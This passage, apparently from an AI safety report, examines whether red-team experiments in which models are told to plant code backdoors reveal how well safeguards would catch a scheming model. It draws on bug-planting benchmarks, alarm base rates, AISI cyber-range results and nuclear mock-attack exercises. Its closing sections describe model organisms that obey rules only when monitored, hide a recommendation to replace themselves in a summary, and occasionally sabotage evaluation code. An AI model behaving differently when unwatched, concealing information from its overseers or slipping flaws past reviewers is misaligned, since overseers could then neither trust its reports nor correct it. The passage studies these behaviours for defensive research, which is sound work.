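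Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* for fuzzers, which look for bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets. The targets were open-source programs with planted bugs, including the database SQLite, with 160,000 lines of code, and the network analyser tcpdump, with 129,000. The experiments lasted between one and 28 days and used about 83.5 years of processor time in total.

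In 16 of these targets, the fuzzers together found 828 of 978 planted bugs. Of the 150 they missed, 96 were in a single target where nobody had shown that any input could trigger the bugs. The same targets also contained at least 50 organic bugs that people had already reported publicly, and the fuzzers found none of them.

Most of the planted bugs came from LAVA, a tool that inserts bugs automatically. It runs a program on a sample input and finds input bytes that hardly affect what the program does. It then adds code that corrupts the program's memory if those bytes have a particular value. LAVA can insert bugs only in code that runs on the sample input, so Bundt and colleagues looked at how far the bugs were from what they call the main path, the code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. In the three targets with known organic bugs, 172 of 204 planted bugs were on the main path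 or one step away from it.

The organic bugs were often harder to reach. In SQLite, the inputs known to trigger organic bugs ran 10,454 blocks of code, and the fuzzers never reached 34% of them. In file, a program that identifies file types, the fuzzers reached all but 13 of 1,831 blocks and still failed to trigger the known bugs, two of which lay at least two functions away from the main path. Developers had also been running fuzzers on file for years, so they had probably removed the easy organic bugs before the experiment started, whereas the planted bugs were new and nobody had yet removed the easy ones.

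But some of the difference came from the experiment's setup. The planted bugs caused crashes on their own, whereas most of the organic ones were visible only with a memory checker, which the researchers had left off. For tcpdump, all 17 organic bugs with a known triggering input also required command-line options that the experiment did not use, so no amount of fuzzing could have found them. The fuzzers had a fair chance at only a few of the 50 bugs, which makes finding none of them less striking. Bundt and colleagues report that much-improved versions of two fuzzers later found three of the four known bugs in the file utility, though only occasionally.

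The study concerns accidental memory errors and tools that do not read code as a language model does, so its figures do not directly measure how often an AI reviewer would miss a deliberate backdoor. Its explanation is more useful. LAVA's bugs were easy to find partly because LAVA had to confirm that they worked, which kept them close to code that was easy to run. A code-backdoor experiment imposes a similar requirement when it makes the attacker name an exploit input. This requirement excludes very little in an 18-line program, but in a large repository it would favour flaws in the parts of the program that the attacker could most easily run and understand.

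Planted flaws can also share features that make them easier to find. Many of LAVA's bugs depended on a single fixed number that appeared in the program. When Bundt and colleagues gave AFL, one of the fuzzers, a list of the numbers in each program, the number of bugs it found in day-long runs rose from 15 to 655 out of 861. There is little reason to expect the list to help as much with organic bugs.

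Risse and colleagues found a similar weakness in datasets of organic flaws. They trained a simple classifier to separate vulnerable from secure functions using only word counts, which gave it no information about how the code worked. It did about as well as the best published tools. In a code-backdoor experiment, one model usually writes all the backdoors from one set of instructions, so they could easily share patterns of wording or structure that a safeguard can pick up. Testing the safeguard on backdoors written by a different model or by people would give a more convincing result.

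### Whether planted flaws are easier or harder

Planted flaws differ a good deal depending on who or what creates them. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared 2,669 artificial bugs with 80 real vulnerabilities. In the two collections made by automatic tools, about nine in ten of the values that an input has to match before the program reaches the flaw were 32-bit integers. In the real vulnerabilities only 17% were, and single characters were the most common type. A third collection, which security experts wrote by hand for a contest, was much closer to the real vulnerabilities, with 32-bit integers making up 21.5% of the values. The experts' flaws still differed in other ways. For example, the program transformed the input before reaching the flaw in only 40% of them, compared with 62% of the real vulnerabilities.

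Such differences can change which tool looks better. Geng and colleagues cite a comparison by Wang and colleagues in which the fuzzer Angora found almost all of LAVA's planted bugs and AFL did worse. But AFL found several real vulnerabilities that Angora missed in eight 24-hour runs. A company that compared the two only on planted bugs could have chosen the wrong one for its own software.

Flaws planted by hand have sometimes been harder to find than real ones. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, studied eight C programs. One had about 5,900 lines and 38 real faults. The other seven had between 137 and 513 lines, with faults that ten people had inserted by hand and tried to make realistic. Because the real and hand-planted faults were in different programs, the researchers compared both kinds with mutants of all eight programs.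 A mutant is a copy of a program with one small change made automatically, such as a different arithmetic operator or a missing statement. Tests detected the real faults about as readily as the mutants, but detected the hand-planted faults less readily.

This is the opposite of what Bundt and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible. An automatic tool that puts bugs next to frequently run code will tend to produce ones that are easy to find, while people who think about each fault can produce hard ones, even in short programs. A directed attacker is more like these people because it reads the program and chooses what to change, so its backdoors may not be easier to find than organic flaws. However, neither study included flaws designed to get past a reviewer, and the real faults in the Andrews study all came from one program.

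There is also evidence that planted faults can be a useful guide to real ones. Just and colleagues collected 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs, and generated 230,000 artificial ones, called mutants. For 73% of the real faults, a test that exposed the fault also detected mutants that the earlier tests had missed. Test collections that detected more mutants also tended to be better at detecting real faults. Real-fault detection was more strongly related to mutant detection than to the share of the code that the tests ran.

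Some of the other 27% of real faults resemble security flaws. In one case, a developer forgot to call a function that makes text safe to insert into a web page, a mistake that none of the usual kinds of mutant reproduces. Just and colleagues could not think of any suitable kind of mutant for 63 of the 357 faults. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) also reports earlier findings that a typical real fault is more complex than a mutant.

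Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) later found the correlation weak in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, although the test collections that detected the most mutants did detect significantly more real faults than randomly chosen collections of the same size. Part of the disagreement is about method, because larger test collections tend to detect more mutants and more real faults simply by being larger. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the relationship between fault detection, test adequacy criteria, and test set size*, found substantial confusion in the field about whether and how to control for size.

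Planted flaws can help people improve a safeguard even if the percentage it catches in tests poorly predicts the percentage it would catch in practice. If a team changes its reviewer until it misses fewer planted backdoors, the reviewer has probably improved, unless it has only learned the habits of the model that planted them.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran for automated security systems, tested the detection of planted flaws under more realistic conditions. In the finals in August 2025, AI systems searched real open-source projects for planted flaws and wrote repairs without human help. DARPA reported that the finalists found 54 of the planted flaws and 18 organic ones, which the organisers had not planted. Unlike the fuzzers in the Bundt study, these systems found both kinds. Nobody knows how many organic flaws the projects contained, so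 the detection rate for those flaws is unknown. Because the organisers planted flaws to make a good contest, the results are better evidence about searching large codebases than about catching an author who wants a flaw to go unnoticed. AI systems have also improved since then, so the results are out of date as a guide to what a reviewer could find in 2026.

### When attacks are rare

Experimenters choose what share of their samples contain backdoors. Half is convenient because it gives them plenty of attacks to measure the miss rate and plenty of programs without backdoors to measure false alarms. In a company's repository the share could be thousands of times lower, so a larger fraction of alarms would be false even if the monitor's error rates stayed the same.

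Let $p$ be the share of changes that contain a backdoor, $d$ the share of backdoors that the safeguard detects, and $q$ the share of honest changes that it flags by mistake. The probability that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,q}$$

Suppose the safeguard detects 90% of backdoors and flags 1% of honest changes. For 100,000 changes, the expected numbers are as follows.

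| Share of changes with a backdoor | Backdoors detected | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |

The safeguard is equally good in every row and always misses 10% of backdoors. In the experiment, an engineer who receives an alarm can be almost certain that it is right. But if only one change in 100,000 contains a backdoor, the engineer would investigate more than 1,100 alarms on average to find one backdoor.

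The share of functions labelled vulnerable already varies widely between existing datasets. In the three that Risse and colleagues used, it was 47.9%, 5.4% and 4.5%. They point out that a tool that classifies every function in the third dataset as secure would be 95.5% accurate. With one backdoor in 100,000 changes, a safeguard that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate.

When few changes contain backdoors, a company may have to accept a higher miss rate in order to reduce false alarms. If it can investigate only 100 alarms for every 100,000 changes, it has to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%. It would normally do this by raising the safeguard's threshold for flagging a change, and more backdoors would then fall below the threshold. The miss rate might rise from 10% to 40%, for example. The company needs to know the miss rate at 0.1% false alarms, which an experiment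 that reports misses only at 1% does not provide.

Small experiments cannot measure such low false-alarm rates either. If a safeguard flags none of 200 honest programs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, the usual 95% upper limit. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 honest programs with no false alarms. If one change in 100,000 contains a backdoor, the rate would have to be about 0.0009% for half of the alarms to be right. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 300,000 honest programs.

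A company can reduce the burden by checking each alarm again. Suppose a second reviewer confirms 90% of the real backdoors and dismisses 99% of the false alarms. About 10 false alarms and 0.8 backdoors would remain from the 100,000 changes, so 7 or 8% of the remaining alarms would be real backdoors. This assumes that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. Unusual but honest code might well look suspicious to both, in which case the second reviewer would dismiss fewer than 99% of the false alarms.

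Accidental vulnerabilities complicate the calculation further. If 1% of the 100,000 changes contain one and the safeguard flags half of those, it will raise another 500 alarms. The company would want most of these alarms, since an accidental vulnerability can do as much damage as a deliberate one. But they are not evidence of scheming, and there will be more of them as the safeguard gets better at finding flaws. A flagged backdoor that looked like a mistake would reach the engineers along with about 500 real mistakes.

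## Whether a directed model attacks as well as a scheming one could

A reviewer's miss rate depends on the attacker's skill. The same reviewer might catch nearly all of a clumsy attacker's backdoors but far fewer of a skilled attacker's. A low miss rate against a directed model is therefore reassuring about a scheming model only if the directed model attacks at least as well as the scheming one would. This section considers how good a scheming model's attack would be if it made one, which is separate from whether and when it would attack.

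A directed attacker has help that a scheming model would probably lack, and handicaps that a scheming model might not share. Researchers can measure some of these differences by changing one condition and rerunning the experiment, but they can only estimate others.

### Help that a scheming model may not have

People usually design the attack. A red team can spend weeks writing instructions, seeing which backdoors the reviewer catches and revising the instructions. A scheming model working in a company would have no such practice. Researchers can measure how much this helps by also testing the same model with only an order to attack. If 3% of its backdoors get past the reviewer with the order alone and 12% with the refined instructions, the red team has made the attacker four times as successful. The team should measure both rates on problems it did not practise on, since it may have tuned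 the instructions to the practice set.

Researchers also tell the directed attacker exactly what counts as success. A scheming model would have to work out which flaw in which program would serve its aims, and it might choose badly. Researchers can measure this advantage too, by giving the attacker a vaguer goal.

The directed attacker may also get several tries. With the five that Engels and colleagues allowed, a 20% chance of producing a working backdoor on each try becomes a 67% chance of producing at least one. This is a smaller advantage over a scheming model than it looks, because a model with an ordinary coding job can usually run its own code and check whether a flaw works, though it normally can't check whether the reviewer would notice.

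Finally, the directed attacker could put all its effort into the flaw, because Engels and colleagues gave it a correct solution to each problem. A scheming model in real use would also have to do its assigned work well enough to stay in use, perhaps over many hours. METR's test is closer to this situation, because its agents carry out a second task alongside an ordinary one. In a code-backdoor experiment, researchers could withhold the correct solution and measure how much worse the attacker does.

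An experiment without any of this help would show only what the same model can do unaided. A more capable model might not need the help.

### Handicaps that a scheming model may not share

Developers train their models to refuse to help with attacks, and a red team may have more trouble getting a newer model to attack at all. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to get round a model's refusals to help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests didn't include requests for backdoored contest programs.

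Refusals are easy to count, but their effect on the results depends on the scoring. If a model refuses 40% of the problems and gets a working backdoor past the reviewer on 10% of the rest, its success rate over all the problems is 6%. Refusals don't change a miss rate based only on working backdoors if the refused problems are like the others. If the model refuses the most harmful problems, the experiment leaves out the cases people care about most.

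Evaluators can sometimes get round a model's refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives an example in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers tried those tasks again.

Half-hearted compliance is harder to detect, because a weak backdoor gets the same score whether the model is holding back or can't do better. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* recommends training the model on the task to bring out its full ability, but warns that the training may also teach it new skills, which would make the estimate of its ability too high.

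Such training would also address the directed attacker's lack of practice. Models get a great deal of practice at writing code that passes tests, but a directed attacker may never have practised writing flaws that a reviewer will miss. A scheming model might not have practised this either, although its ordinary training could have taught it something useful if that training rewarded work that only looked right. Researchers can measure how much practice matters by testing the attacker before and after training. If its success rate rises from 5% to 8% and then levels off, lack of practice was a minor handicap. If the rate is still rising when the money runs out, the measured gain is only a lower limit on the effect of practice.

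Outside the large AI companies, researchers who want to train an attacker generally need an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Training the attacker can therefore mean starting with a weaker model.

An attacker that follows human instructions is also limited to what its designers thought of. The overlap between independent teams gives a rough estimate of how many ideas they missed. Say one red team finds ten weaknesses in a safeguard, and another finds eight, four of which are on the first team's list. The second team has found 40% of the first team's weaknesses. If it has also found 40% of all the weaknesses, there are 20 in total. The two teams have found 14 of them, so six are still unknown. Ecologists estimate fish populations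 in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if the teams think alike, which is likely if they have similar training and tools.

### When the attacker is less capable than the models in question

Claims about scheming are often about models more capable than any the researchers tested, and this is the hardest handicap to correct for. König and colleagues use the term proxy model for a small model that stands in for a large one in an experiment. When the claim is about future models, the directed attacker stands in for them in a similar way.

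In one case that König and colleagues cite, researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxy models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But such predictions work best for quantities that change smoothly with size, such as how well a model predicts text, and they often fail when the training recipe changes. A future scheming model would probably differ from today's directed attackers in training as well as size.

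Prediction is harder still for emergent behaviour, which appears only above some level of capability. König and colleagues point out that, by definition, nobody can study such behaviour with a proxy below that level. If a certain kind of backdoor requires the attacker to keep track of how a dozen files interact, an attacker that can't do so will never write one. Researchers then can't measure a miss rate for that kind of backdoor, however many times they run the same attacker.

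Some thresholds are less abrupt than they look. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker completes 32 steps in a row, each with the same independent chance of success $s$. The chance of completing the attack is

$$P(\text{complete}) = s^{32}$$

The chance of completing the whole attack is about 3% if the attacker succeeds at each step 90% of the time, 19% at 95% and 52% at 98%. At 90%, ten attempts would probably all fail, and a tester might conclude that the model can't carry out the attack. Counting the steps the model completed would give the tester earlier warning.

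AISI has a test of this kind called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

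A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the simulated attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, Mythos Preview's rise from three to six between versions could be chance. But the newer version also completed another simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had never finished. Developers can update a model without changing its name, so a miss rate reported for a named model may not apply to the version a company is using a month later.

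These targets were easy because nobody was defending the networks and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved it. The table's run counts for this test come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and leave out one GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure problem cut short.

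| Reported in 2026 | Simulated attack | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
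| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Testing only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy would have given a success rate of zero, but the next generation of models succeeded every time. The successful models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that none of AISI's earlier simulations had produced this behaviour.

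The result has important limits because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The network also had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack. But Help Net Security also reports that AISI thinks better tools, bigger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

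All these tests involve breaking into networks, which is a different skill from hiding a flaw from a reviewer, and the two skills may improve at different rates. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, describes separate tests for evasion and for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Even within a single set of hacking challenges, success rates rose unevenly from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 15% to 30% on medium ones.

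In the experiment by Engels and colleagues, more capable attackers didn't raise the miss rate for working backdoors, and this may hold more generally. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it is encouraging. But the experiment used short programs and models available in 2025, so it couldn't test kinds of backdoor that those models were unable to write.

The pace of change gives a rough sense of how old a result can be before it needs repeating. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, an attacker one year behind the best models can handle tasks only about a sixth as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend.

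### Whether generous help makes the test conservative

Redwood Research argues that giving the red team generous help is conservative, because a safeguard that works against an attacker with every advantage should also work against one with fewer.

The argument is sound as long as the attacker with help really is the stronger one. But help makes up for a lack of skill only where the helpers have the skill themselves. For each skill $k$ that an attack needs, let $d_k$ be the directed attacker's level, $h_k$ the level its helpers can lend it, and $s_k$ the scheming model's level. As a rough condition, the test is conservative if

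$$\max(d_k, h_k) \geq s_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

People can easily give the directed model a plan and knowledge of the safeguard. It is much harder to give it the ability to write a convincing flaw in a particular program, because the model has to write each flaw itself. For that skill $h_k$ is close to zero, so the condition fails if the scheming model is the better programmer. The condition is rough because people and models can sometimes do more together than either could alone, and because strength in one skill may compensate for weakness in another.

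The METR researcher who stood in for a model at Anthropic met the condition easily, but people can't count on being more capable than every future model. Zero Energy's designers worked with a security company, SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's security. Experts like these would be excellent help for a red team, yet the models, given an objective but no human guidance, found routes that the designers hadn't deliberately included. It is therefore risky to assume that human help will keep a directed attacker ahead, although this result doesn't prove that the models were better hackers than the designers, who were building a network rather than attacking one.

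As new models appear, a red team can check whether its refined instructions still help by comparing them with a bare order to attack. If the instructions quadruple one model's success, raise the next model's slightly and reduce the third's, they have started to limit the attacker.

Even valuable help may not make up for the attacker's handicaps. In the earlier example, help raised the attacker's success from 3% to 12%. If a more capable model could reach 30% without help, the experiment would still understate the threat by a factor of 2.5.

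Researchers need evidence about the real case to know which way a proxy is biased, as the privacy experiments that König and colleagues discuss show. Researchers know that fine-tuning, or further training, on private text exaggerates leakage because they also have evidence about original training, in which a model usually sees a text once and quickly forgets most of what it saw early on. Overestimating leakage can cause problems too, since a developer who relied on the estimate might give up performance for privacy protection that the model didn't need.

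Researchers have no such evidence about scheming models. Some conditions make the directed attacker too strong and others make it too weak, so researchers can't call the experiment conservative just by listing the ways they helped the attacker.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tested the guards at nuclear power plants against directed attackers since 1991. In these force-on-force exercises, a team plays terrorists trying to sabotage the reactor. Nobody can run the test with real terrorists, just as nobody can run one with real scheming models.

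*Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined reports on 80 of these evaluations, each of which could include several mock attacks. The attackers were off-duty guards, guards from other companies and plant managers. The guards had trained to defend a plant but not to attack one, and the managers had little training even in defence. Some attackers had an interest in losing, because a defeat would make the plant's security look good. The attackers generally carried rubber guns, and in one exercise the judges could not tell when someone had fired or whether anyone was hit.

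Off-duty guards presumably knew far more about a plant's defences than a terrorist would, but this advantage could not make up for their lack of training in attack. The US Department of Energy, which runs similar exercises at its own nuclear sites, used attackers trained in offensive tactics and taught to think like an adversary.

The defenders also had up to 12 months' notice from the NRC, and many plants used the time to add guards, training or barriers. According to the reports, 45 plants did so, and 10 of them (22%) lost at least one mock attack, compared with 19 of the other 35 (54%). The plants chose for themselves whether to prepare, so preparation may not explain the whole difference. An NRC official also told GAO that the reports undercounted the extra guards. Still, a plant could return to its normal level of security after the exercise, and its result would then no longer reflect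 its actual defences. A company would make the same mistake if it tested a careful, expensive code reviewer and then used a cheaper one every day.

The NRC also defines the attack that plants must be able to withstand, including the number of attackers and their weapons. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) found that the commissioners had left out two weapons their own staff thought terrorists could plausibly use. Since the plants had built their defences around the official definition, GAO concluded that their ability to stop a real attack depended on how closely it resembled that definition. A code-backdoor experiment is similarly limited by the red team's ideas about what an attacker might do.

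By 2006 the attackers had military training and laser equipment that recorded hits. At one site GAO observed, at least some attackers got into the protected area in all three mock attacks. The owner said it then spent $37 million on improvements, and the plant passed a second inspection. GAO still noticed artificial conditions that favoured the defence. Attacks usually began soon after the agreed start time, and during one safety check an employee's gestures may have given away that evening's targets. Exercises also ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, so the inner defences often went untested.

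According to a 2026 NRC background paper, the exercises still reveal weaknesses that don't appear in plants' written security plans, even after more than twenty years of improvements. The industry manages the teams that play the attackers, though NRC inspectors and advisers from US Special Operations Command oversee them to prevent conflicts of interest. In 2025 the industry's trade association proposed ending the NRC-led exercises and letting plant owners run the process. An AI company that tests its safeguard with its own red team has a similar conflict of interest, because a weak attacker makes the safeguard look good.

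## Whether a scheming model would act like one told to attack

When a red team tells a model to plant backdoors, it gives the model a goal and a chance to pursue it in every problem, and it makes the decision to attack for the model. A model that nobody had told to attack would need its own goal, presumably from training, and would have to decide when to act on it. Backdoors might not help with that goal, and the model might attack once in ten thousand tasks or never.

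A miss rate doesn't show whether a scheming model would act like one told to attack. Researchers have studied this by training models that might scheme without being told to, and by giving ordinary models the chance to misbehave.

### Aim, occasion and decision

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) uses 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as dismissing a security incident. In one, the model sorts messages for a chief executive and could hide one that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it reviews work by copies of itself and could recommend deploying them even though they cheated on their tasks. A safeguard that reads code would have nothing to check in either case, because the harm comes from a missing message or bad advice.

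Even if a model does want to plant backdoors, the share that a safeguard misses depends on which tasks the model attacks. Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 coding tasks, and its safeguard would miss 40% of backdoors in 100 of them and none in the other 900. If the model were told to attack on every task, the safeguard would miss 4% of its backdoors. If a scheming model attacked only on the 100 tasks where the safeguard is weak, the safeguard would miss 40%. The scheming model would need to know which tasks those were, because if it chose tasks at random, the safeguard would miss only 4% on average.

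A scheming model may also be inconsistent in deciding whether to attack. Developers run many copies of a model at once, and each copy may have to work out for itself whether an attack is worthwhile. If the model attacks on one task in 10,000, a company that gives it 5,000 tasks a year should expect one attack every two years. The miss rate would be the same as if the model attacked on every task, but the expected harm would be far lower.

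Telling a model to attack can therefore make the risk look smaller or larger than it is. If a scheming model could choose good moments to attack, the measured miss rate is too low. But a scheming model would probably attack less often than one told to attack, so assuming the same rate would overestimate the number of attacks.

### Ways to build a model that misbehaves

Nobody has a confirmed scheming model, so researchers who want to study motive have to build a model organism. *Three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) sorts these models by purpose. Worst-case organisms are meant to be as hard as possible for a safeguard to handle, and Ward counts the models that red teams optimise to attack among them. A natural organism comes from a plausible change to ordinary training and shows how a failure might arise. Researchers train the worrying property directly into a constructed organism to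 see how a model with that property behaves.

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that a model organism can show that a failure exists but can never prove that it doesn't. Ward replied that researchers need good reasons, not just hope, to believe a worst-case organism is harder to stop than a real scheming model.

*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off, taken from Ward, between how reliably a model organism shows a behaviour and how plausibly that behaviour could arise in a developer's ordinary training. Researchers can usually get more of one only by giving up some of the other.

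| How researchers produce the behaviour | How reliably it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that encourages it | Often very reliably, but a small change of wording can remove it | Whether the model would do it without the prompt |
| Training on demonstrations of it | Reliably, if the training works | Whether it would arise in training that contained no demonstrations |
| Training that gives the model traits from which it might follow | Less reliably, and not in every model | Whether ordinary training would produce those traits together |

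Hopman and colleagues studied the effect of prompts in a 2026 benchmark of scheming. In one scenario, called Cost Cutting, an AI agent summarises a spreadsheet that recommends replacing the agent, and another model judges whether the summary hides or distorts the recommendation. According to Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, who reused the benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro hid or distorted it in 3% of runs, and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 never did. When the instructions began with a passage encouraging the agent to act on its own initiative, Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose to about 90%. Claude Opus 4.1 reached only 5% with a similar passage. Hopman and colleagues concluded that scheming was rare and brittle unless a prompt was designed to bring it out.

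The 90% figure mostly shows the effect of the passage, so it is weak evidence of what Gemini 3 Pro would do without it. A directed attacker's behavior likewise mostly shows the effect of its instructions, which are even more explicit.

Training a model on demonstrations of a behaviour can make that behaviour last beyond one prompt. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents" on examples of deceptive behaviour set off by an artificial trigger. They then tested whether safety training would remove the deceptive policy. The experiment could not show how often such a policy would arise by accident, because the researchers had trained it in deliberately.

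Training a model to show one behaviour can damage it in other ways. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when making a yes-or-no decision. Compared with the model they came from, these models scored 86% on conversation quality but only 47% on how natural their written reasoning looked. Using a different method to retrain them on the same rules repaired much of the damage. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that many published model organisms had become worse at following instructions and less consistent in their preferences.

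Such damage could mislead someone testing a safeguard. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning might catch a damaged model organism because its writing is odd, but miss a scheming model that writes normally.

### A model that schemed without demonstrations

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues set out to build a natural organism from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. They gave it four traits, each of which they argue ordinary training could produce:

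- It wants to give as much help as possible to all people over time, and values its own continued operation only as a means to that.
- It follows rules because of the consequences of breaking them, and doesn't treat them as binding in themselves.
- It acts on realistic probabilities instead of worst cases.
- It can tell whether someone is monitoring it.

Most of the training material for the first three traits was 11,298 documents written by another AI model, none of which mentioned monitoring or described a model that behaves differently when watched. The researchers then trained the model on 718 worked examples of tasks. One hundred of these taught it to understand a file that records whether a reviewer is present. Most of those came in pairs in which the file's contents differed but the model took the same actions, so the examples never taught it to act differently when unwatched.

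In the next stage the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. They ran this training separately in three settings, each with a company rule that made the model less helpful to users. As a sales agent, it had to push an expensive plan on customers who needed only the free one. As an assistant, it had to pass questions about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model. As a programmer, it had to skip an automatic check for coding errors when the user was on the free tier. The model read in a document that someone might review its sessions and that it could be taken out of service for breaking the rule.

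Following the rule earned the highest reward, and every training session was monitored. A model that always followed the rule would therefore earn the same reward as one that followed it only when monitored, so the reward did not favor the honest policy.

To measure the difference in behaviour, the researchers compared how often the model followed the rule in each condition:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{follows rule} \mid \text{monitored}) - P(\text{follows rule} \mid \text{unmonitored})$$

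The experiments also included a control model that had learned to read the monitoring file but had none of the other training. The gaps after reinforcement learning come from four runs in each setting.

| Setting | Organism's gap before | Organism's average gap after | Control's gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10 points | 95 points | 6 to 39 points, depending on the run |
| Routing questions | 18 points | 43 points | None |
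| Coding | 1 point | 61 points | None |

Results varied considerably between runs. The gap in the routing runs ranged from 26 to 71 points. One coding run finished at 2 points because the stopping rule ended training before the model had learned much.

The model's written reasoning suggests why it behaved this way. In one sales conversation, it recognised that the free plan suited a nonprofit, noted that a reviewer was watching, and weighed overcharging the customer against the loss to future visitors if the company shut the assistant down. Before reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about oversight in this way in 2% to 26% of the cases in which it followed the rule while monitored, and afterwards it did so in 92% to 100%. Another AI model classified the reasoning, and the researchers had not yet checked its classifications against human judgements.

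The gap would be hard to interpret without the reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the control's gap in sales was 35 points and the organism's was 10. But when the control followed the rule, it was usually because the rule was company policy, and it sometimes followed the rule when unwatched too. The control also had far less training than the organism, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the traits from that of more training.

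With more training in the routing setting, the model began to follow the rule whether or not anyone was watching, and the gap fell to 6 points or less in three of the four runs. In the sales setting, the gap stayed above 80 points in every run.

The researchers got mixed results when they repeated the sales experiment on other models. On Qwen3.8-27B, three of four runs reached gaps of 96 to 100 points. The researchers classified the model's motives in two of the runs, and in one it was mostly just following policy. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B already had a gap of 31 points before reinforcement learning, and training did not increase it. The method did not work on the Nemotron models, some of which rarely read the monitoring file.

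### What the organism did with a chance to sabotage code

When unwatched, the organism schemed by recommending the cheaper plan, answering the question itself, or fixing coding errors that the company had told it to leave. None of this involved backdoors, so someone reviewing its unwatched code for them would have found code better than the company's rule required.

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues also tested the organism on scenarios from Hopman's benchmark. In Cost Cutting, it hid or distorted the recommendation to replace it in 13% of runs before reinforcement learning, while the original Kimi model and the control never did. After reinforcement learning, the rate was between 4.5% and 11%, depending on the setting and the prompt. Reinforcement learning had widened the gap in sales, routing and coding, but it had not made the model more inclined to protect itself. When the model hid the recommendation,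 it mostly cited the disruption to the executives it served, and seldom its own survival.

A second scenario is closer to a code-backdoor experiment: the agent writes code for an evaluation and could secretly make it worse. The organism and the versions of it trained with reinforcement learning did so in one of 600 runs. Each combination of model and condition had only 25 or 50 runs, and finding no sabotage in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, so the test could have missed occasional sabotage.

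In a third scenario, someone offers to guarantee the agent's deployment if it puts a backdoor in software that checks payments. No model accepted the bribe in more than one of 25 runs.

The model organism met much of the definition of a scheming model, yet it almost never behaved like a model told to attack. But it is only one kind of scheming model. The researchers chose its traits because they expected scheming to follow from them, and they worded users' requests partly to bring out the benevolent kind of scheming. A backdoor might be more useful to a model trained to care about something else.

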